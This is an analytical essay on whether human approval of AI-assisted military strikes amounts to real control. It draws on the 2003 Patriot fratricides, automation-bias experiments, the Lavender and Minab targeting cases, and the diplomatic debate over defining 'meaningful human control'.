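When a person must approve every strike, that person can already stop any of them, so a duty to keep the ability to intervene would add little. It is unclear whether officers really use that power. No state defends purely nominal approval, but it is hard to establish when an officer's approval is nominal in practice. The evidence consists of accident inquiries, press reports that rely heavily on unnamed officials, and a few experiments with cadets and members of the public.

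### The Patriot in 2003

The best-documented cases come from the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot crew can choose semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only when a person authorises the shot, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. They had about one minute to decide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004), three times as long as the officer has in the approval case.

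The crew broke no rules. The American investigators concluded that it had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in accordance with its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry looked at why following the procedures had led to this result, and found several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq had.
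- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training did not focus on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.
- The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder for the other set had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

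The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More time would therefore have helped, but mainly by bringing new information, since the crew had almost nothing at the time to check the computer's classification against.

A Patriot shot down an American F-18 on 2 April, after commanders had tried to add a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how they put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot, not to approve one. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its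 own seeker and found the F-18.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of both incidents at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that American batteries made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley diagnosed automation bias in the crews, but placed much of the blame on the people who designed the system, wrote the procedures and planned the training.

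The crews had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, with eight interceptions and a probable ninth. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, over 4,000 for every Iraqi missile. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, though this is a rough figure because some flights passed many batteries and others none. But real missiles were so rare that these two mistakes made up nearly one in five engagements. A person deciding whether to approve a shot needs to know how often engagements are mistaken, but everyday experience of the system suggests the much lower rate per sortie.

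The board recommended more operator oversight and control. The Army changed its training to include similar incidents and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications, although Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made the training substantially longer. The Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain it.

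Two incidents are too few to show how often crews defer to the system when it is wrong, and the full inquiry reports are classified. Hawley had also warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so the accidents confirmed a view Hawley already held. Even so, the British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley agree that the crews' training encouraged them to trust the system. Hawley adds that American air defences had long required "positive human control", which in practice could mean little more than having somebody at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

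### Four failures of air defence

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts looked for the same problem in other countries. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems with automated features and studied four sets of failures in detail: the Patriot incidents, the American cruiser *Vincennes*'s downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Iran's downing of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020.

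Bode and Watts argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, whose role is both minimal and "impossibly complex". An operator has little to do most of the time, then has seconds to judge whether a complicated system is right. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control at that point. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decision instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort the attack.

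The Iranian case illustrates all three. The operator of a short-range missile launcher near Tehran had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and had no full picture of civilian traffic. Superiors had repeatedly warned that American cruise missiles were on their way. The operator tried to get authorisation, could not get through, and fired. All 176 people on the aircraft died. Much of this account comes from the Iranian commander responsible for air defence, who had an obvious interest in describing the disaster as one operator's mistake. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the launcher was in manual or automatic mode, though they think manual more likely. It is also uncertain how much control humans had over the launcher that shot down flight 17.

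The *Vincennes* case is not simply one of excessive trust in machines. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, claiming that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. That is doubtful, because the Pentagon's investigators found that the system could not determine aircraft types. Either way, the crew would have done better to believe the display. Telling operators to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some disasters and cause others, unless operators can also tell when the machine is likely to be wrong.

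Bode and Watts chose cases in which people had died, so their study cannot show how often crews stop a bad shot. They published it with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and support a new treaty. These are good reasons not to treat the four cases as typical. But the cases do refute the common assumption that having an operator at the controls makes long-serving air-defence systems unproblematic.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

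An experiment can vary the advice people receive and count their mistakes, which an inquiry after the event cannot do. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, practised five times, and then classified ten aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each partly obscured picture.

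Participants gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether this adviser had finished extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to be overconfident. On this account, complete beginners distrust the machine, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better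 at judging when to trust it.

These percentages measure how often participants changed their answers, including when they switched after correct advice and so used the software well. The peak of 25 per cent is therefore not a rate of harmful automation bias. Most participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The curve does show that knowledge affects deference.

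In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment with 236 future officers, all cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they separated good advice from bad. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

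The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, but those trials include ones in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was incorrect, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. The civilians in this comparison hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

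Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably inflated. If 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials, which is close to the published total of 516. That total therefore seems to include trials in which the software agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

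The main result is encouraging for armed forces, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were better at the task, with 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent. The cadets' advantage in the main result remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both differences. Military training may explain it, as they suggest, but the experiment did not compare trained with untrained cadets. The civilians had also taken part three years before the cadets, and only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey.

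The most important difference between the experiments and the approval case is that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the software's, while the officer sees the nomination first and may never form a separate opinion. Refusing also had no consequences in the experiments, since no superior was waiting and no enemy would escape. Real officers might therefore follow bad advice considerably more often than the cadets did, though they might also be more careful because lives depend on the answer.

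More accurate software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### The allegations about Lavender

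The 20 seconds in the approval case match an allegation about the war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The investigation described an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to Progressive Hub, the sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems.

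According to +972 Magazine, the officers alleged that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army did not require officers to examine why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. In the Longreads (2024) extract, one source said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

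The army rejects this account of the human role. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. The column also repeats the investigation's claim that about 10 per cent of Lavender's targets were errors.

Part of the army's reply is compatible with the allegation, since a person who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves it has formally made the decision. The dispute is about how carefully people reviewed the names. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian*. This gives some reassurance about the reporting, but it is not independent evidence because the sources were the same. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation of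 December 2024. In their view, the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence in an identification commanders required before a strike.

If they are right, commanders made the important decision earlier, when they chose that level of confidence. This is a form of indirect control, and the commanders can be asked to justify the level they chose. But accepting a certain share of errors does not verify any particular target, and the law requires those responsible to do everything feasible to verify each one.

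If the officers are right, the content of the check is even more troubling than its length. Checking that the target is male would catch the occasional case in which the software confused a man with a woman. However long it took, though, it would rarely catch a civilian mistaken for a fighter, because most such civilians are presumably men.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

American forces used AI on a larger scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an American corps had earlier used it to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000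 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Individual approvals could have taken longer, because many teams work at the same time and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This is an informed opinion, and no published figure shows how long reviewers spent on a target.

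On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

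How the school became a target is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. It also cited officials involved in a Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline overstates them, since the officials listed AI as one cause among several. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says the basic problem was that the site had changed and the military had not adequately updated its record of it. The Pentagon has not published its review, so AI's role remains an allegation.

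In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not settle whether anyone controlled the strike. If the reports about old images are accurate, an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the official record would have found that they matched. A conscientious officer with plenty of time could still have approved the attack. To catch the mistake, somebody needed a recent picture of the site or a reason to ask how old the record was.

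The missiles used in the Iran school strike were reportedly Tomahawks, which fly to a target that planners have already chosen, so the strike would fall outside the UN's description of an autonomous weapon. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer nevertheless saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

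US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program could help a great deal if it compares the record with newer images or flags records that nobody has checked for years. But if it uses the same outdated record, it will repeat the first program's mistake and appear to the officer to confirm it.

### The approval case in numbers

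Invented numbers can illustrate what a review can achieve. Suppose the software in the approval case nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two officers each review the full list without refusing any correct nomination. The officer who spends 20 seconds on each target catches 20 of the errors, and the one who spends ten minutes on each catches 80.

| Invented review | Errors caught | Strikes approved | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong | Officer's time |
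|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 20 seconds each | 20 | 980 | 80 | 8.2% | 5.6 hours |
| Ten minutes each | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% | 167 hours |

The quick review is better than nothing, since it prevents 20 wrong strikes in less than a working day, but its result is much closer to that of no review than to that of a careful one. A government could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike in both of the last two rows.

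The careful review takes 161 more hours and prevents 60 more wrong strikes, which is about 2.7 hours of an officer's time for each wrong strike prevented. At the pace of the first day in Iran, 21 officers working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That is a small number of officers for a large military, so where reviewers have only seconds, the cause may be a staffing decision rather than an unavoidable feature of fast warfare. However many officers are available, ten minutes may still be too long for a target that will soon move.

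The number of refusals is a poor measure of control. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, an officer who rejects every fifth nomination without looking at it will, on average, reject 20 wrong ones and 180 correct ones. Of the 800 strikes that remain, 80 are wrong, the same 10 per cent as with no review. A military that cites hundreds of refusals as proof of human judgement would also need to show that its officers refuse wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones.

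Extra time helps only with errors the officer can see. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong nominations come from an outdated database, and that the officer has no other source. Those 50 will look correct however long the review takes. If the officer catches 80 per cent of the other 50, 60 of the 960 approved strikes will still be wrong, or 6.3 per cent. Recent images would help more here than another ten minutes.

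The calculation's weakest assumption is that a longer review catches four times as many errors, which none of the experiments measured. Horowitz and Kahn gave people seven or ten seconds, but they also made the pictures harder to read in the more difficult rounds, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

### Which conditions matter, and how good the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for *independent information*. The British board found that a better view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado, and the Iranian operator also lacked such a view. If accurate, the Minab reports suggest the same problem in a slower decision. An officer with no source besides the software and its underlying data can check only whether the software's output is consistent. This evidence comes from accidents, and no experiment has yet tested how much a second source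 improves the review of AI nominations.

An officer needs *time* to review a target, because nobody can read a file in a second, but the evidence does not support any particular minimum. One minute was too little for the Patriot crew. Twenty seconds might be enough if other people have already vetted the target, as in Ekelhof's F-16 example. A rule that sets a minimum time without specifying what the officer must check would be easy to satisfy and achieve little.

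The evidence on *workload* is mostly indirect. The pace in Iran and the small number of people that Maven requires make it plausible that reviewers have too much to do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, also warns that time pressure and complexity can make oversight more formal than meaningful. But the experiments involved only ten decisions each, so they don't show how well an officer would review the five-hundredth nomination of the day. Too little work can also be harmful. The general who asked for Hawley's study described a Patriot operator's day as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

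There is the least evidence about the *authority to refuse*, although it is hard to imagine nominal approval without some pressure to agree. The Patriot crews were formally free to hold their fire, but their training taught them to engage early. Lavender's users allegedly had sweeping permission to adopt its lists, which made approval the easy choice. No experiment has given participants a commander who wants more targets or a reason to fear the consequences of refusing, though researchers could add both without much difficulty.

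The inquiries also point to a fifth condition, *knowledge of how the software fails*. The Army had test results showing that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but its crews did not know about them. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and followed bad advice less than half as often, though the experiment does not prove that knowledge was the reason. An officer who knows that a program often relies on old records knows to check for them in a 20-second review.

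An armed force could directly test whether an officer's approval amounts to control. It could slip target nominations it knows to be wrong into the officer's queue, block any resulting strike, and count how many the officer refuses. If the officer approves false nominations as readily as correct ones, the approval is nominal, regardless of the officer's rank or the time spent. This would test what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, and governments that promise human approval of every strike could publish the results.

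## Whether an undefined term protects human control or empties it

An armed force that tests an officer by adding false target nominations to the queue must still decide how many the officer has to reject to pass. No agreed text sets that number, because states have never defined human control over weapons. Leaving the term undefined may have made agreement possible, but it may also let armed forces describe almost anything as control.

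### Three kinds of openness

A term is *vague* if it has clear cases but no sharp border. Ten minutes is enough time to examine most targets and one second is not, but there is no exact point at which the time becomes enough. Lawmakers can remove vagueness by setting a number, as they do with speed limits, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

*Open texture* is a different problem, which arises when a rule's drafters did not foresee a case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The drafters were thinking of cars, so when a child brings an electric toy car, someone has to decide whether peace in the park matters more than the child's pleasure, which the drafters never considered. Rules on autonomous weapons have open texture too. Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, describes a network in which one unit finds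 a target, another validates it and a third attacks, and the units may swap roles as circumstances change. A rule drafted with one operator and one weapon in mind does not settle who must control what in such a network.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with respectable arguments on each side. One of his examples is democracy, a word nearly everybody uses as praise. Democracy has several parts, such as the power to vote a government out, equal access to office and active participation, which people rank differently. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie also required the disputants to look back to a shared model, since otherwise they might just be using one word for two different things.

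The term "meaningful human control" is open in all three ways, but Gallie's account fits the dispute best. No state defends meaningless control, and the parties mostly rank the same elements of control differently. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, compares several lists of these elements. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics, asked for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators, but not for a way to abort.

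American and Sri Lankan diplomats could agree on every fact about the munition, including its exact flight time, and still disagree about whether anybody controls it, so the search case is not a borderline case.

The parties even share a rough model of human control. Crootof describes a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action a weapon takes, and hardly anyone would deny that this person is in control. The parties disagree about which features to keep when nobody can approve every action. The United States would always keep the informed judgement, while Ireland would also keep the power to act on it after launch. This fits Gallie's account only loosely, because states never adopted this model or any other.

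A numerical threshold can make a vague term precise, and a court can decide cases that the drafters did not foresee. But defining a contested concept settles the dispute in one side's favor, which is very hard to do in a forum where any state can block a text.

### The case for leaving it open

Crootof thinks the phrase's imprecision may be its strength, and imagines three states to show why. One requires informed human approval of each action, another wants an operator who can veto the weapon's actions, and the third considers the original programming sufficient human control. All three could support "meaningful human control", but no definition would suit them all. States similarly agreed that everyone has a right to life despite disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment.

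Events since 2016 give this argument some support. The guiding principles of 2019 covered only "human-machine interaction", but in September 2026 the same group, including Russia and the United States, adopted a report that requires control and human judgment. It probably would not have done so if the report had needed to define those terms.

An undefined term can also accommodate new technology. A definition from 2013 that relied on a radio link, for example, would have needed revision once armies began flying drones on fibre-optic cables.

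Other undefined terms in the law of war have gained a more specific meaning through use. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all "feasible" precautions but does not define the word. States interpreted it as what is practicable or practically possible, and tribunals then applied the rule to particular attacks. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions when its aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The commission counted against Eritrea that two of the four bombing runs had landed far from their targets and that it had done too little afterwards to prevent a repetition. Under that reasoning, the duty can include learning from earlier targeting errors.

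In Geneva, Ukraine's delegate cited another example, the "reasonable military commander" standard, crediting it to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The phrase appears in a report from 2000 to that tribunal's prosecutor about NATO's bombing campaign. In a 2003 case about the siege of Sarajevo, the judges similarly asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. That standard is still open-ended, but a commander who ignores a report that a building is full of families would fail it.

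These precedents provide weaker support than they seem to. "Feasible" gained a specific meaning because it was in a binding rule and somebody with authority applied it to real attacks. The elements of September 2026 are not binding, and no court applies them. Crootof expects the meaning of human control to come partly from the legal reviews of new weapons that states carry out under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. But governments seldom publish these reviews, so other states rarely have the chance to object to a lenient interpretation.

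Crootof also compares the phrase with the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which has a less encouraging history. Campaigners argued that the ban already covered anti-personnel mines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The open-ended ban never settled the argument, and the states that wanted to eliminate the mines had to write a specific treaty.

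### The case for saying more

According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the experts on 1 September 2026 that the absence of a definition can be "a deliberate strategy", but that states must then choose it "with our eyes open". The delegate warned that certain actors could use the gap to act against the letter and spirit of IHL. Ukraine wanted the text to keep certain criteria, though it did not ask for a full definition. One criterion was that people can determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. This is a sensible compromise, because delegations that cannot agree on a definition of control may still agree on some things it must include.

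The term leaves open what people must control and what kind of control they must have, as well as how much control is enough. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* identifies several meanings for each word in the phrase. Crootof points out that the requirement could cover the whole weapon, only its "critical functions" or each individual attack, and that a commander who sets the rules of engagement exercises a different kind of control from one who orders a strike.

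Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* shows why it can matter whose control counts. In its invented scenario, a drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and asks for authorisation to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone attacks with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The article argues that it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful human control. That is right, since somebody must have built or configured the drone to attack if the operator did not respond. But a government could present that earlier decision as the human control the rule requires, and critics would have little basis for objecting if the term were undefined.

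As early as the 2015 expert meeting, several states called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the meeting report that Crootof quotes. The report also records a warning that using the concept as a legal criterion could undermine existing targeting law by introducing ambiguity.

Crootof argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions should serve as an "interpretative floor" for the term, and that states should reject any definition that prioritizes human control even when this increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. Crootof's main objection is to the robot arms control committee's list. If every attack required full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting, many ordinary weapons would become unlawful, because nobody can call back a projectile. Crootof also considers a commander who must choose between a precision-guided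 munition and a bomber with a pilot. The pilot may offer more human control, but the munition is often safer for both sides, since it keeps the crew out of danger and its accuracy reduces the force needed.

This is convincing against the strictest definitions. But Crootof's floor limits how much control a definition may demand and sets no minimum beyond existing law. The hypothetical state that counts programming alone as control would meet it as long as its attacks comply with IHL, which is already required. The floor therefore does not answer Ukraine's warning. A real minimum could start from Article 36's original case and specify that a person who approves whatever the computer indicates, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack.

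Crootof also doubts Human Rights Watch's argument that requiring meaningful human control would make it possible to hold somebody legally liable. Crootof replies that if a well-tested weapon does something unlawful and unforeseen, nobody has acted wilfully, so still nobody can be convicted under international criminal law. Crootof would instead make states pay compensation for such "war torts".

### Telling clarification from erosion

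Between 2013 and 2026, diplomats changed the wording in five main ways:

- They dropped adjectives, first "meaningful" and later "context-appropriate".
- They replaced or reordered the nouns, as when "interaction" stood in for "control" or "human" moved behind it.
- They moved control earlier in time, so that a determination before launch could be enough.
- They turned duties into examples, from measures that states "should ensure" to measures that control may "include".
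- They narrowed the class of weapons, for instance by excluding attacks on targets that a person has determined.

In the talks on which weapons to cover, Israel wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. Its delegate argued that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human", according to a United Nations transcript. The deletion would have narrowed the class of weapons covered and moved the decisive human act to an earlier time.

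Supporters tend to call such changes clarification, while opponents call them erosion. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Belgium was already complaining in March 2026 about deletions made in a "consensus spree". But the number of deletions proves little, because a shorter text is not necessarily weaker.

A better test is to apply each new wording to the same three cases and check whether it permits more than the last. A wording can allow a case, forbid it or leave it arguable. A new wording clarifies the rule if it settles an arguable case either way, and erodes the rule if it makes a forbidden case arguable or allowed. Supporters of a change from arguable to allowed should admit that it makes the rule more permissive as well as clearer.

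The cases need a few more details to give definite results. Suppose the search is over a populated valley, and nobody can recall the munition, but it destroys itself after two hours. In the approval case, suppose the officer's approval is nominal and the weapon could strike without it. IHL applies throughout, so the table covers only what the words about the human role add to it.

| Wording | Ship-defence case | Search case | Approval case |
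|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's demand, 2013 | Arguable | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Allowed | Arguable | Arguable |
| Draft report, July 2026 | Allowed | Arguable | Exempt if the approval counts as choosing the target |
| Chair's suggestions, 1 September 2026 | Allowed | Allowed once the commander determines in good faith that it will comply | Exempt if the approval counts as choosing the target |

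Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack, with adequate information about the target, which the commander in the search case lacks. The word "interaction" excluded none of the three cases. The December text restored some of the lost limits by requiring that the people responsible be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, and it is doubtful that they could do so over a populated valley. The 2026 texts then removed part of what the December text had restored.

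The adopted report's wording is therefore weaker than the wording of 2013 or December 2025, but stronger than that of the 2019 principles, because it at least requires control. Campaigners and diplomats who disagree about the trend may be starting from different years.

The test also shows which changes mattered. Deleting "context-appropriate" changes no result in the table. Reordering the nouns doesn't either, as long as the text specifies that human beings exercise the control. Moving the human decision to before launch changes the result in the search case, and the exclusion for chosen targets changes the result in the approval case. Turning duties into examples would matter if the commander set no time limit. Delegations spent much of the final session on the order of two nouns, which was among the least important changes by this measure. Deleting "meaningful" could matter more in the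 approval case, since a person who presses a button by reflex does have control in a thin sense.

Three cases are a small sample, however, and they miss some changes to the text. Digital Watch summarises the rolling text of 8 November 2024 as prohibiting the use of these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the text stated only that such judgement and control "is needed". That is weaker than a ban, but the same cases are arguable under both versions. The test also misses the deletion of the July draft's requirements of predictability and reliability, because the munition in the search case works as its makers expected. ICRC (2026) valued those requirements as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

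Some late changes may have widened the rule. An earlier draft described an autonomous weapon as having "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted report refers to weapons and components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same. Sari doubts this, because the new words could cover a loose network whose sensors were not designed for a particular weapon. On the other hand, the adopted description refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which resembles Russia's proposal. But according to the United Nations transcript, the chair's test of capability also applies to this phrase, so a weapon that could kill is covered even if nobody dies.

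A defender of the 2026 wording could reply that "meaningful human control" never had an agreed meaning to lose. No text adopted by the experts contained the phrase, and Crootof found nearly as many understandings of it as there were writers on the subject. This reply is correct about the law, since no state gave up an existing duty when the adjective disappeared. It is less convincing about the drafts, since anyone can compare their wording. But those drafts were the chair's proposals, and some states had never accepted them. "Erosion" therefore fairly describes what happened to Article 36's demand and to the drafts of 2025 and 2026, but not what happened to the law.

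### The same vocabulary in general AI policy

The phrase has spread well beyond weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* notes its use for self-driving cars and medical AI. Calvert (2025) found many diverging ways of putting it into practice and, in response, proposed common principles in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. A side event during the final session in Geneva, listed by UNODA under a title that referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", compared the European Union's AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI and considered what they imply for the weapons talks.

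Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses the term "human oversight" and requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, such as in policing.

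Article 14 is more specific about the overseer's abilities than most of the weapons drafts. But it does not define "effectively", and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum time for a review and no share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch, so it does not establish when oversight becomes nominal. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so these requirements do not apply to the officer in the approval case.

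*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, reports Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned of a point at which AI improves itself without human direction, so he means control over AI's development as well as its use. The statement leaves open which humans must have control (a company's engineers, a government or the public) and whether they must be able to halt the work or need only approve a research plan. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, among other subjects, during its G20 presidency in 2027, and could answer these questions there.

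Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither wording specifies what the person must know, when they must act or whether they must be able to stop an attack. "Involved" is the weaker of the two, because it would cover both a commander who launches a munition and then loses contact with it and an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds.
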